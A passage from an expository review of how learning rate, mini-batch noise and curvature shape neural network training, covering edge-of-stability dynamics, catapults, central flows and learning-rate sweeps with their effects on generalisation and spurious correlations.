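In the hill example, the slope that matters is the average over the places the weights visit. Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, built a general theory on this idea. They followed the point y that SGD would reach at each update if that update had no noise. The actual weights differ from y by η times the noise, and SGD computes the next gradient there. On average, y therefore moves by gradient descent on a smoothed loss, whose value at each point is the average of the real loss over a cloud of nearby points. The cloud grows with η. Smoothing removes narrow dips and the bumps between them but leaves wide basins in place.

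In one experiment, SGD ran on a spiky one-dimensional function from 100 random starts at each noise level. With no noise, the runs got stuck in dips all over the function. With too much, they wandered at random. At intermediate levels, every run ended in a region around the solution, and restarting from there with less noise brought them closer. This gives a reason for starting with a large learning rate and then lowering it.

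Their theorem assumes one-point convexity, which means that the component of the smoothed loss's negative gradient towards one target point is always at least a fixed multiple of the distance to that point. Under this assumption, with probability at least one half, SGD gets close to the target and stays for a long time in a region around it whose size grows with η.

The theorem also requires η to be below 1/(2L), where L bounds the curvature of the loss. At such a rate, a noise-free step covers at most half the distance to the bottom of a parabola, so the iterates don't bounce from side to side and all the smoothing comes from the noise. With η = 0.1, the curvature could not exceed 5, whereas a network at the stability limit for that rate has a sharpness of 20. The theorem therefore describes a regime with smaller steps, relative to the curvature, than the one Xing and colleagues measured.

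To check the assumption, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet (a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier ones in its block) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At the start of each epoch they compared the downhill direction with the direction to the final weights. The angle between the two was less than 90 degrees in every case except early in the DenseNet runs on CIFAR-10. This also held at random points within a distance of 0.5, which is longer than any SGD step. They did not see this pattern in a VGG network, the type that Xing and colleagues used for most of their main results.

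This is good evidence for the assumption in two kinds of network, but it casts some doubt on the idea that noise smooths barriers away. If barriers lay between the weights and their destination, the unsmoothed gradient should have pointed away from the destination in some places, and it almost never did. However, the check did not examine the valley floor. A random shift of length 0.5 in a space of a million dimensions hardly moves the weights along the few steep directions, so the sampled points were about as high on the valley walls as the path itself.

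Noise can also trap the weights. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) constructs losses on which this happens. In one example, a single weight w has two training examples with losses ½w² and −w², and SGD picks one at random for each update. The average loss is −¼w², which has its maximum at w = 0. Full-batch gradient descent moves w away from this maximum at any learning rate. SGD multiplies w by 1 − η or 1 + 2η with equal probability, so a typical pair of updates multiplies it by (1 − η)(1 + 2η). At η = 0.25 the product is 1.125, and w moves away from the maximum. At η = 0.8 it is 0.52, and w shrinks towards the maximum. Above about η = 1.28, the updates become unstable and w moves away again.

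So a larger learning rate can make escape slower or impossible. The example depends on noise that vanishes at w = 0, unlike the constant noise in the height formula. Ziyin and colleagues point out that the noise can vanish in a deep network when the weights of all its layers are zero. They also object that Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption already implies that the loss is close to convex before any smoothing.

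### Steps longer than the bumps

Gradient descent with large steps can also pass small bumps without any noise. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (Kong and Tao, 2020) studies losses made of a smooth large-scale shape plus fine ripples, such as ½x² + 0.001·sin(1000x). The ripples are only 0.001 high, but their slope reaches 1, which is steeper than the parabola wherever x is between −1 and 1. Gradient descent with η = 0.0005 that starts anywhere in that range therefore stops in the nearest dip.

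At η = 0.1, a typical step is many ripples long, so each step lands at an essentially arbitrary point on a ripple. The ripple slope therefore acts like noise with variance ½, although the calculation is deterministic. By the height formula, x spreads around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The weights never settle, but they stay near the bottom of the large-scale shape, which the small-step run may not reach.

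Kong and Tao proved that such descent is chaotic for one weight when the ripples are fine enough. They also showed that, under further conditions, its long-run distribution approaches the one that random noise would produce. On a parabola, the resulting height is ησ²/4, as in the small-step version of the noise formula, where σ² is now the variance of the ripple slopes.

Kong and Tao's experiment does not settle whether networks have such ripples. They trained a network with 16 hidden units to predict the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Full-batch gradient descent kept fluctuating at η = 0.02 but reached a local minimum at η = 0.0005. Ripples could explain the fluctuations, but ordinary bouncing at the stability limit would also produce them.

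Measurements of sharpness are evidence against ripples. The model works only when the ripples' curvature is far above 2/η. In the example, the curvature reaches 1,000, while 2/η is 20. In full-batch training, the measured sharpness usually stays close to 2/η, whereas ripples much finer than the steps would push it far higher. The argument is weaker for networks with ReLU units, whose outputs have kinks that do not show up in second derivatives, but it holds for the smooth networks that Cohen and colleagues tested.

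### One big swing at the start

If neither noise nor ripples explain a long-lasting bounce in full-batch training, the curvature has to be involved. The simplest case occurs in the first few updates. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, analysed a network with one hidden layer of n units and no non-linearity. It has two lists of weights, u and v, and its output is f = u·v/√n. They trained it on one example whose correct answer is 0, so the loss is ½f². The curvature λ is the sum of the squares of all the weights divided by n. Each update changes f and λ exactly as follows:

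f(t+1) = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)·f

λ(t+1) = λ + (ηf²/n)·(ηλ − 4)

The equation for f is the familiar parabola rule with a small extra term. The equation for λ is new: when ηλ is below 4, every update lowers the curvature, and large outputs lower it fastest. With n = 100, a starting curvature of 2 and a starting output of 1, the stability limit is η = 1. At η = 1.3 the equations give:

| Update | Loss | Curvature λ |
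|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 5.92 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 8.07 | 1.57 |
| 5 | 4.77 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.81 |

At η ≈ 1.3, the loss rises sixteenfold while the output flips sign at each update. The curvature falls below 2/η (1.54), and the loss then collapses. Lewkowycz and colleagues called this the catapult effect. At η = 0.5, the loss drops almost to zero in a single update and the curvature stays at about 2. In their model, gradient descent diverges when η exceeds four divided by the starting curvature. In networks with ReLU units, the maximum η was about twelve divided by the starting curvature. Experiments with a fully connected network on MNIST and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 showed the same early spike in the loss, which lasted fewer than ten updates.

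The catapult takes the weights high up the walls and leaves them in a flatter place, but in this model they pass no barrier on the way. The loss is zero wherever u·v = 0. From any such point, the weights can shrink towards zero without raising the loss, and the curvature falls as they do. A level floor therefore connects the sharp solutions to the flat ones, and a run with small steps stays at the sharp end because nothing moves it along the floor.

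Whether the flatter region also gives better accuracy is a separate question. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of updates, the best accuracy always came from learning rates large enough for a catapult. When they instead fixed the product of η and the number of updates, the wide ResNet still did best at such rates. In a smaller convolutional network, accuracy was about the same across learning rates and did not correlate with curvature. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) extends the theory to deep linear networks and to classification losses, where the effect depends on how separable the two classes are.

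### Swings that keep coming back

The catapult happens when the starting curvature is too high for the learning rate. More often the curvature starts low and grows. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks by full-batch gradient descent, sharpness tended to rise while it was below 2/η. They named this progressive sharpening. In a VGG network on CIFAR-10, trained with steps small enough to follow gradient flow (the continuous downhill path), sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay stable throughout, a run would need η below about 0.0009 and at least 16,622 updates. Cohen and colleagues trained the same network in 329 updates at η = 0.16.

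The stability limit stops sharpness from rising without stopping training. In a small network with η = 0.01, the weights began to swing along the sharpest direction when sharpness passed the limit of 200. The swings grew until the loss spiked about 215 updates later, and then it resumed its fall. In another run, sharpness had reached a limit of 200 when Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate at update 6,000, which raised the limit to 300. Sharpness began rising at once and stopped only near the new limit. The same behaviour appeared in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a small language model, although sharpness rose less in very wide networks and on easy tasks. Nobody had explained why sharpness rises, and Cohen and colleagues did not claim that sharp solutions generalise worse.

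Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained why the swings do not grow without limit. A valley that narrows as it descends shows how:

loss = ½zx² − 0.02z

A simple model is gradient descent on the loss L(x, z) = ½zx² − 0.02z, which has a valley floor at x = 0. The floor slopes down towards larger z, and the curvature across the valley is z, so the valley gets sharper as it descends. With a learning rate of η = 0.2, motion across the valley is stable only while z is below 2/η = 10. Below this limit, x shrinks towards 0, and z then rises by about 0.004 per update. Above it, x swings from side to side with growing size. The slope along z is ½x² − 0.02, so once |x| exceeds 0.2, descent pushes z back towards the wider part of the valley. When z falls below 10, the swings shrink, and z starts rising again once |x| is below 0.2.

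In general, a swing of size x adds ½x² times the gradient of the sharpness to the gradient of the loss. Descent therefore lowers the sharpness as well as the loss. The stronger the swing, the stronger this effect, which makes it a feedback loop. Damian and colleagues described it with two equations, where y is the sharpness minus 2/η:

x(t+1) ≈ −(1 + ηy)·x

y(t+1) ≈ y + η(α − ½βx²)

Here α measures how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. The two effects balance when x² = 2α/β. In the narrowing valley, α = 0.02 and β = 1, so x = ±0.2. They also proved that, under conditions they checked on standard networks, gradient descent stays close to a path that minimises the loss while keeping sharpness at or below 2/η. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues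 built a simple function with the same behaviour and proved that descent on it ends with sharpness just below 2/η.

This mechanism renews the swing without noise, so it could explain why Xing and colleagues saw full-batch gradients keep reversing for 1,500 updates. It also complicates their account in two ways.

The swing grows and shrinks around its balance value. In the continuous version of the two equations, if x is 0.01 when z reaches 10, z cycles between about 9.7 and 10.3, while the size of the swing varies between 0.01 and 0.57. The height above the floor ranges from 0.0005 to 1.6. In the low part of each cycle the weights are practically on the floor, where a bump would have its full effect.

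A larger learning rate can also give a smaller height. The balanced swing is 0.2 at any η, because it depends only on α and β. It occurs where the curvature is 2/η, so the height is ½ × (2/η) × 0.04, which is 0.2 at η = 0.2 and 0.4 at η = 0.1. The run with the smaller step travels further into the narrow part of the valley before it starts swinging, and from then on its swings reach a greater height. In a network, α and β change from place to place, so this calculation does not predict how a network will behave. It does show that large steps do not always keep the weights high, even when the swings come entirely from the step size.

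In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) designed a search that finds a very large step at every update while still guaranteeing convergence, and ran it with full-batch descent on 5,000 images. The product of step size and sharpness was above 2 from the start and for most of training. In many runs, sharpness fell to its lowest possible value, which for squared-error loss is 2/K when there are K classes. Some of these runs then got stuck for many updates at saddle points, which shows that a large step can lead the weights to a flat region where the network has learned almost nothing. Capping the step size at K let the weights move through slightly sharper regions, and those runs trained successfully.

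### The path through the middle of the swings

The individual swings are hard to predict, but their average effect is easier. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, derived an equation for the smoothed path through the middle of the swings. With one swinging direction, it is

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ½v∇S]

where L is the loss, S the sharpness, ∇ the gradient and v the average squared size of the swing. They did not fit v to data. Sharpness stays at 2/η, so v has to be exactly large enough to cancel the rise that descent would otherwise cause. That gives v = 2α/β, the same balance as before.

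One test of the equation used a vision transformer (an image classifier with the same basic design as language models), trained with η = 0.01 on part of CIFAR-10. Sharpness reached 200 at about update 2,900. After that, gradient flow drifted away from the actual weights, but the central flow stayed close to them. The predicted v also matched the measured size of the swings. At about update 3,600 the weights began to swing along a second direction as well, and a general version of the equation handled that too.

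For full-batch training, the middle path defines the floor more cleanly than the lowest of ten points on a segment does. The loss at the weights is the loss on the middle path plus a contribution from the swings, roughly v/η when one direction is swinging. The loss on the middle path falls smoothly even when the training loss jumps around.

In principle, the swings can help the weights over a hill on the valley floor. The round hill lowers the curvature across the valley from 10 to 9, so a swing in x pushes z towards the top of the hill. A bump that fades up the walls is equivalent to a stretch of floor with lower curvature, at least for small swings. An entropic barrier is the reverse, a stretch of higher curvature.

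At the edge of stability, however, the push is only strong enough to cancel the rise in sharpness. Putting v into the equation shows that the loss along the middle path changes at the rate

−η(|∇L|² − (∇L·∇S)²/|∇S|²)

The bracket can't be negative, so the middle path never goes uphill. By this account, swings caused by step size alone can hold the weights on the side of a hill but can't, on average, take them over it. This fits the smooth decline that Xing and colleagues saw in the lowest points of their full-batch run.

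The argument applies only to averages, and a brief surge like the one in the narrowing valley can push harder than the average for a few updates. It also relies on an approximation that breaks down if the bump is much narrower than the swings. It covers only full-batch training, because the theory has no counterpart for SGD yet. Training with noise can behave differently because noise keeps x moving even when the sharpness is below 2/η, which is how the run at η = 0.19 gets past in the hill example.

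### Adding the mini-batch noise back

With small batches, the sharpness of the full training loss settles below 2/η, with smaller batches giving lower values. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) asked whether SGD has its own stability limit, and first distinguished two causes of oscillation.

Noise makes the weights swing even on a gentle slope. When they swing, the average of gᵀHg divided by the squared length of the full gradient settles at 2/η, where g is a mini-batch gradient and H the Hessian. On the noisy parabola, the average of gᵀHg is a(a²x² + σ²) and the squared full gradient averages a²x². Putting in the settled value of x² from the height formula gives a ratio of exactly 2/η, whatever the curvature. A ratio of 2/η therefore proves only that the weights are swinging, not that the curvature has reached any limit.

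Andreyev and Beneventano distinguished the two kinds of oscillation by changing the settings partway through training. When they raised the learning rate or cut the batch size, oscillations caused only by noise grew a little and settled again, while those caused by excessive curvature blew up in a catapult. The noise-driven oscillations lasted for most of training, but catapults appeared only after a different quantity, which they named batch sharpness, had reached 2/η. Batch sharpness is the average curvature of each mini-batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient, with larger gradients weighted more heavily.

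Batch sharpness can be much higher than ordinary sharpness. Suppose a model has one weight and two training examples, whose losses have curvatures of 1 and 9 and are both minimised at zero. The full loss has a curvature of 5, so full-batch descent is stable up to η = 0.4. With batches of one, the example with the higher curvature also has the larger gradient, so it counts for more in the batch sharpness, which is (1³ + 9³)/(1² + 9²), or about 8.9. At η = 0.3, SGD diverges even though full-batch descent converges.

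In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed there at every batch size they tried. SGD therefore reaches an edge of stability through curvature, in addition to its constant noise-driven swinging. The bouncing that Xing and colleagues saw under SGD could have had either cause, and their measurements did not distinguish between the two.

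Andreyev and Beneventano did not explain how far the ordinary sharpness would fall below the limit. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derived a formula for it by adding noise to the equations of Damian and colleagues. The noise adds η²σ² to the average of x² at each update, exactly as in the height formula. But the swings still have to average x² = 2α/β, or else the sharpness would keep rising or falling. The only way to have both is for the sharpness to drop until the valley shrinks the swings fast enough to make up for the noise:

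sharpness ≈ 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α)

In the narrowing valley with η = 0.2 and σ² = 0.2, the formula puts the sharpness at 9.5 instead of 10. Halving the batch size doubles σ² and lowers the result to 9.0. Solving the height formula directly gives 9.47 and 8.87, so the approximation gets worse as the noise grows. Liao and colleagues reported that the predicted gaps matched measured ones in three types of network on CIFAR-10, across a range of batch sizes and learning rates. Their proof covers a limited stretch of training with a single swinging direction.

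On a parabola with fixed curvature, doubling the noise variance doubles the height. In the narrowing valley, doubling it moves the weights to a flatter part of the floor, leaves the swing at 0.2, and slightly lowers the height, from 0.19 to 0.18. So where descent keeps making the valley narrower, more noise or a larger step mostly affects where along the valley the weights end up. The original formula still holds for the many directions in a network whose curvature does not adjust in this way.

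## Learning-rate sweeps and test accuracy

In a learning-rate sweep, researchers train the same network many times, changing only the learning rate, and compare the results. If larger steps carry the weights past barriers and into better solutions, test accuracy should rise with the learning rate. In most sweeps it does, up to a point. The best initial rates lie in a narrow band just above the largest rate at which training can still settle into a minimum.

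### From speed to accuracy

In the early 1990s, when LeCun and colleagues worked out the largest safe learning rate, researchers usually wanted a large one to speed up training. Accuracy became a reason later. In 2017 Jastrzębski and colleagues linked a larger ratio η/B to flatter minima and better generalisation, and in 2020 Lewkowycz and colleagues found their best accuracies at rates large enough to cause a catapult.

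Li, Wei and Ma (2019) offered a different reason, based on the order in which a network learns. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, summarise this line of work as showing, on specially built problems, that networks learn the more complex patterns at small learning rates. A run should therefore start at a large rate to learn the easy-to-fit patterns first, then lower the rate, which reduces overfitting.

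By 2023 the usual advice was to start training at a learning rate high enough to prevent convergence but not high enough to cause divergence. Lobacheva, Pockonechnyy and colleagues (2023), in *Large Learning Rates Improve Generalization*, pointed out that this range is wide and that nobody had worked out which part of it is best. They and an overlapping group, Sadrtdinov and colleagues, set out to find the best part.

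### The learning rate a normalised network experiences

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, such as batch normalisation, which complicate an ordinary learning-rate sweep. With these layers, only the direction of the weight vector affects the output, but its length still affects training. If the vector is ten times longer, the gradient is ten times smaller, and the weights have to move ten times as far to turn by the same angle.

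The rate that matters is therefore the effective learning rate, η/ρ², where ρ is the length of the weight vector. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 10, it is 0.001. If ρ doubles, it falls to 0.00025. The gradient is always at right angles to the weights, so every plain gradient step makes the vector longer. Even with a constant η, the effective rate can shrink during training, by an amount that differs from run to run.

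Kodryan, Lobacheva and colleagues (2022), in *Training Scale-Invariant Neural Networks on the Sphere Can Happen in Three Regimes*, removed this drift. They froze the last layer and the adjustable parts of the normalisation layers, so the output depended only on the direction of the remaining weights. After every update they rescaled those weights to their original length, which kept them on a sphere. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs with batches of 128, at effective learning rates from 0.0000001 to 5.

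### Convergence, equilibrium and divergence

Kodryan and colleagues distinguished three kinds of behaviour. At small rates, the training loss fell towards zero, which they called convergence. At medium rates, it fell for a while and then fluctuated around a fixed level, which they called chaotic equilibrium. At the largest rates, the network did no better than random guessing, which they called divergence.

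They explained the boundary between convergence and equilibrium with a loss that has only two weights:

loss = x²/(x² + y²)

Multiplying both weights by the same number leaves this loss unchanged, so we can keep them on a circle of radius 1. The loss is lowest at x = 0. Near that point y is close to 1 and the loss is close to x², a parabola with curvature 2. Gradient descent therefore converges if η is below 1, the stability limit for this parabola.

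Above η = 1, the jumps on a true parabola would grow for ever. On the circle they can't, because the loss curves less and less as the weights move away from the minimum. Instead, x ends up jumping between two opposite values, with the loss at ½(1 − 1/η) after every step:

| η | Final loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.40 |

This calculation has no noise, so the step size alone keeps the weights above the floor, and a larger step keeps them higher. The narrowing valley in the previous section gave the opposite order because the larger step stopped the weights in a gentler part of it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which order a real network follows.

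In Kodryan and colleagues' networks, larger steps did mean a higher loss. Each learning rate in the equilibrium range had its own loss level, and changing the rate mid-run moved the loss to the new rate's level. They also measured the loss along straight lines between the weights at different epochs of the same run. At the lower and middle equilibrium rates, the loss was much lower in the middle of the line than at its ends, so they wrote that the run "hops along its walls". This is some of the best evidence for the first link of the 2018 claim, that large steps keep SGD high above the floor. It doesn't show whether the step size or the noise is responsible, because they fixed the batch size at 128, so the noise scale η/B rose along with η.

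The same lines give little support to the second link, that the valley floor has barriers. At the lower equilibrium rates, the loss along them was almost convex. Humps in the loss appeared only at the highest equilibrium rates, especially between epochs that were far apart.

Kodryan and colleagues proposed a different kind of obstacle. They measured sharpness mainly by the average length of the mini-batch gradient, and found that it was highest right at the boundary between convergence and equilibrium. The largest Hessian eigenvalue followed the same pattern. They guess that every run has to get through a zone of high sharpness before it can reach a low loss, and that only runs with small enough steps manage it. Such an obstacle would hold back large steps and let small ones through, the opposite of the barriers in the 2018 claim.

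### A narrow band just above the threshold

The weights of a network in equilibrium are still bouncing, so finding out where training has taken them requires lowering the learning rate and letting them settle. Lobacheva and colleagues did this in 2023, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues extended the work a year later.

Their main network was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again with its weights on a sphere and a batch size of 128. They first trained it for 200 epochs at a fixed learning rate, which they called pre-training. They then tried two ways of finishing from the resulting weights. In fine-tuning, they trained for another 200 epochs at a rate small enough for training to converge. In weight averaging, they continued at the same rate for a few more epochs and averaged the weights saved at the end of each. They repeated this for pre-training rates across the whole range.

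The equilibrium range split into two parts. The researchers named the lower part, just above the convergence threshold, 2A, and the upper part 2B.

| Pre-training rate | Test accuracy after fine-tuning | Fine-tuned copies of the same pre-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | No better than the best constant rate | Stay together unless the new rate is much larger |
| 2A | Highest, and the same for every fine-tuning rate | Close together, with no error barrier between them |
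| 2B | Lower, and different for different fine-tuning rates | Drift apart, with barriers in training error |
| Divergence | Sometimes better than starting from scratch at a small rate | About as far apart as two random networks |

In the convergence range, a larger pre-training rate gave better test accuracy, and neither averaging nor fine-tuning at a smaller rate improved on it. Fine-tuning at a much larger rate helped, but only about as much as using that rate from the start. The best plan in this range is to use the largest rate that converges.

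Networks pre-trained at a 2A rate had not reached a low training loss, but after fine-tuning they were more accurate on test images than any network trained at a constant converging rate. Even the smallest fine-tuning rates worked, although training from scratch at those rates led to poor solutions. The best pre-training rate was a little inside the 2A band, not at its very edge.

With pre-training in 2B, most of the advantage disappeared. But lowering the rate from 2B to 2A for 200 epochs before dropping to a converging rate restored accuracy almost to the best level. Common schedules pass through 2A on the way down, so a starting rate that is too high reduces accuracy only slightly. This explains why the narrow band is easy to miss in practice.

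Divergent pre-training sometimes helped runs that continued at a small learning rate, even though it had moved the weights almost at random. Sadrtdinov and colleagues think it helped because it left some groups of weights with much smaller norms than others. A group with a small norm has a high effective learning rate, so parts of the network still trained with large steps.

The convergence threshold also depends on how long training lasts. To check whether small steps could eventually reach the best solutions, the researchers trained networks at rates close to the threshold for up to 20,000 epochs, a hundred times longer than the usual pre-training. Training did converge at some rates that had seemed too high, and test accuracy was about the same as after 200 epochs of pre-training at that rate followed by fine-tuning. But the time needed rose so steeply with the rate that the researchers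 doubt any constant rate can reach the best accuracy in a realistic time. The final cut in the rate therefore mainly saves time, and the accuracy seems to depend on the rate used before the cut.

The pattern held in more ordinary conditions. It also appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. With a standard ResNet-18, momentum, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and randomly altered training images, the best fine-tuned networks reached about 95% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, matching a standard schedule. The advantage of 2A was less obvious in a vision transformer, and both the gain from 2A and the loss from 2B were slight in the small convolutional network.

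Kodryan and colleagues had already found something similar with cosine schedules, which lower the rate smoothly to zero. Over 200 epochs, their ordinary ResNet-18 did best with starting rates between 0.02 and 0.5. Runs that started lower spent nearly all their time at rates low enough for training to converge, and runs that started higher spent too little time at small rates to reach a low loss.

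### Where barriers could fit in

The barrier account on its own predicts that a larger learning rate always does at least as well as a smaller one, because a run higher above the valley floor clears more barriers. The poor results in 2B do not fit that prediction. A second effect could explain them, for example that weights bouncing too high are no more likely to end up in a good basin than a bad one, but that effect would need evidence too.

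Sadrtdinov and colleagues cited the 2018 study for their explanation of 2A. They suggested that the weights bounce between the walls of a "bowl" whose bottom is a convex region of good solutions. On this view, bouncing helps because it finds the right bowl, and the weights can move easily across the bowl's floor because a convex region has no barriers.

Their fine-tuning runs are also close to the test needed for the third link, in which copies of the same weights continue at different learning rates. If there had been a barrier between a 2A network and its good solution, the copies with the smallest steps should have got stuck in front of it. Instead, they reached the same accuracy as the copies with larger steps, and there was no barrier on the straight line between the two kinds of copy. Any benefit these networks got from large steps therefore came before the end of pre-training.

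The benefit of a large learning rate may arrive very early in training. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from a starting rate of 0.1 and lowered the rate to 0.001 at different points. Almost all of the benefit had arrived by update 1,000, about two epochs in. This is hard to reconcile with Jastrzębski and colleagues' finding that the length of the first stage still mattered at 10 epochs and beyond, though they used a different network. If the two-epoch estimate is right, the barriers that matter would have to occur in that period, while the loss is still falling quickly.

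Another experiment by Kodryan and colleagues shows how hard it is to identify a barrier from a sweep. They took networks that had converged at a small learning rate and continued training at a larger one. After a slight increase, the weights stayed where they were. After a big increase, the loss rose sharply and the run settled in a flatter region with better accuracy, with a barrier on the straight line between the old solution and the new one. Kodryan and colleagues' explanation was that the first basin was too sharp for the new rate. On a parabola, a learning rate above the stability limit drives the weights out of the valley however high its sides are. Another possible explanation is that the large step carried the weights over the barrier. Distinguishing the two would require basins with the same sharpness but different barrier heights, and no sweep controls those properties.

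Good accuracy at a 2A rate could also come from the higher noise scale or from the greater distance that larger steps cover in the same number of epochs.

### When a flatter solution is worse

The best learning rate can be quite low, as *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* recently showed. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026) trained a three-layer perceptron on MNIST for 20 epochs and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 30, with a batch size of 128 and four learning rates. They also measured the total curvature of the loss relative to how strongly each weight affects the network's predictions. This measure sums over all directions, so it differs from the largest Hessian eigenvalue.

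| η | MNIST accuracy | MNIST relative curvature | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 relative curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.968 | 73,102 | 0.717 | 1,176,416 |
| 0.01 | 0.981 | 7,629 | 0.807 | 386,314 |
| 0.05 | 0.985 | 168 | 0.748 | 148,640 |
| 0.1 | 0.977 | 3,668 | 0.609 | 95,287 |

Of the four learning rates tested, η = 0.05 gave the highest accuracy and the flattest solution on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, accuracy peaked at η = 0.01 and fell by 20 percentage points at higher rates, while the curvature kept decreasing. The best rate therefore differed between the two networks, so calling a rate "large" means little unless we know the threshold for the given network and task.

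Ahmed and colleagues attributed the fall to unstable training, in which the network never settled properly. That would match a learning rate well above the convergence threshold, but they didn't fine-tune the networks afterwards, so we can't tell how good the nearest settled solution was.

Each figure in the table comes from a single run. The fall on CIFAR-10 is too large to be due to chance, because accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point between random starting points in the same researchers' runs with different batch sizes. The small differences on MNIST are less certain.

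Sadrtdinov and colleagues also found that flatness was a poor predictor of test error. When they compared fine-tuned networks at the same training loss, some that had been pre-trained at different learning rates had similar test error, although their sharpness differed almost twofold.

### Fewer features, or better ones

If barriers do not explain the narrow band, something else must explain why solutions reached from 2A are better. Sadrtdinov and colleagues looked at which features of the data the networks used.

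One experiment used an artificial problem with two classes, in which each example had 16 features and any one of them was enough to classify it correctly. After training, the networks were tested on examples where only one feature carried information, and this was repeated for each feature, over 50 runs in total. Networks trained at small rates used all 16 features about equally and none of them reliably. Near the convergence threshold, the networks began to specialise, classifying far better from one feature than from the rest. Specialisation was strongest at 2A rates, where test accuracy after fine-tuning was also highest. At 2B rates, the networks used every feature less well.

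It is harder to say what a feature is in a photograph. The researchers split each image into four parts by spatial frequency, from the constant background colour to the finest detail, and tested the networks on each part separately. A ResNet-18 trained at small rates relied about equally on all four. After 2A pre-training, it relied mostly on medium-scale detail, and fine-tuning strengthened this preference. The small convolutional network specialised much less.

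This differs from two earlier accounts. According to Sadrtdinov and colleagues, previous work had reported that solutions grow steadily sparser as the learning rate rises, but they found that sparsity peaked in 2A and then fell. In one of the best-known earlier results, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that a network hovering at a constant loss during large-step training moves towards solutions in which few hidden units are active. Both results can be right, since Andriushchenko and colleagues studied activity inside the network, while Sadrtdinov and colleagues studied which parts of the input it uses. The results on photographs also don't fit well with the idea that large steps make networks learn whatever is easiest to fit, because medium-scale detail is not obviously easier to fit than background colour, though it is more useful for recognising objects.

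Barsbey and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They studied spurious correlations, patterns that predict the answer only in the training data. In one of their datasets, the colour of a handwritten digit matched its identity in 97.5% of the training images but was unrelated to it in the test images. A network that relies on colour therefore does well in training and badly in testing. They trained each network at a constant learning rate until it classified every training image correctly.

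Larger rates made the networks rely less on colour. The gap between the lowest and the highest test accuracy in each sweep was much wider for big networks than for a simple one:

| Network | Lowest accuracy in the sweep | Highest accuracy in the sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |

Networks trained at larger rates were also easier to compress, keeping more of their accuracy when the researchers removed 10% to 90% of their units or filters. The pattern was similar on several other datasets, including photographs of faces classified by a transformer.

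In these sweeps, the number of active hidden units fell only at learning rates higher than those that already improved accuracy. Barsbey and colleagues concluded that sparse activity is probably a by-product of large learning rates and not the reason they help.

Their own explanation does not involve barriers. Early in training, the network learns the easy pattern, colour, so it gets the 97.5% of images that fit the pattern right and the other 2.5% wrong. Large steps make the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes confident, and a confident mistake has a much higher loss than an unsure one. Suppose the network's score for its preferred class exceeds its score for the other by 1. The loss is then 1.31 on an image it gets wrong and 0.31 on one it gets right, and the misclassified 2.5% make up about 10% of the total loss. If the difference in scores grows to 5, the two losses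 become 5.01 and 0.007, and the misclassified images make up 95% of the total. The gradient then comes almost entirely from these images and pushes the network away from colour. This push is never as strong in a run with small steps, so the network can keep the colour rule while memorising the exceptions.

Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy correlated closely with the peak share of the loss that came from the awkward images. That fits their explanation, but they did not control the share directly, so some other effect of large steps could have raised both. Varying the batch size or the momentum produced almost as wide a range of accuracies as varying the learning rate, so the benefit isn't specific to large η.

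They argued that the same thing happens in ordinary image classification, where backgrounds and textures often appear with particular objects. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained at small rates relied more on backgrounds and colours, while those trained at large rates relied more on outlines. The pictures they showed are a biased sample, because they picked test images that most large-rate networks classified correctly and most small-rate networks did not. But they found the same pattern when they measured how much the networks relied on the background, and again in a test on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs.

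### A solution that large steps can't reach

The learning rate can also rule out a bad solution that is too sharp. *Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) proved a result of this kind for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. These models are trained by denoising score matching, in which a network learns to remove noise added to training examples.

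A network that did this task perfectly would be a bad generator. Suppose the training set has only two examples, the numbers 0 and 1, and we add noise with standard deviation σ. Given a noisy value y, the best guess at the original is

1/(1 + exp(−(y − ½)/σ²))

With σ = 0.5 and y = 0.6, the best guess is 0.60, which lies between the two training examples. With σ = 0.1, it is 0.99995, almost exactly the second training example. The noise is very small in the last steps of generation, so the perfect network always moves towards one of its training examples and can only reproduce what it has seen.

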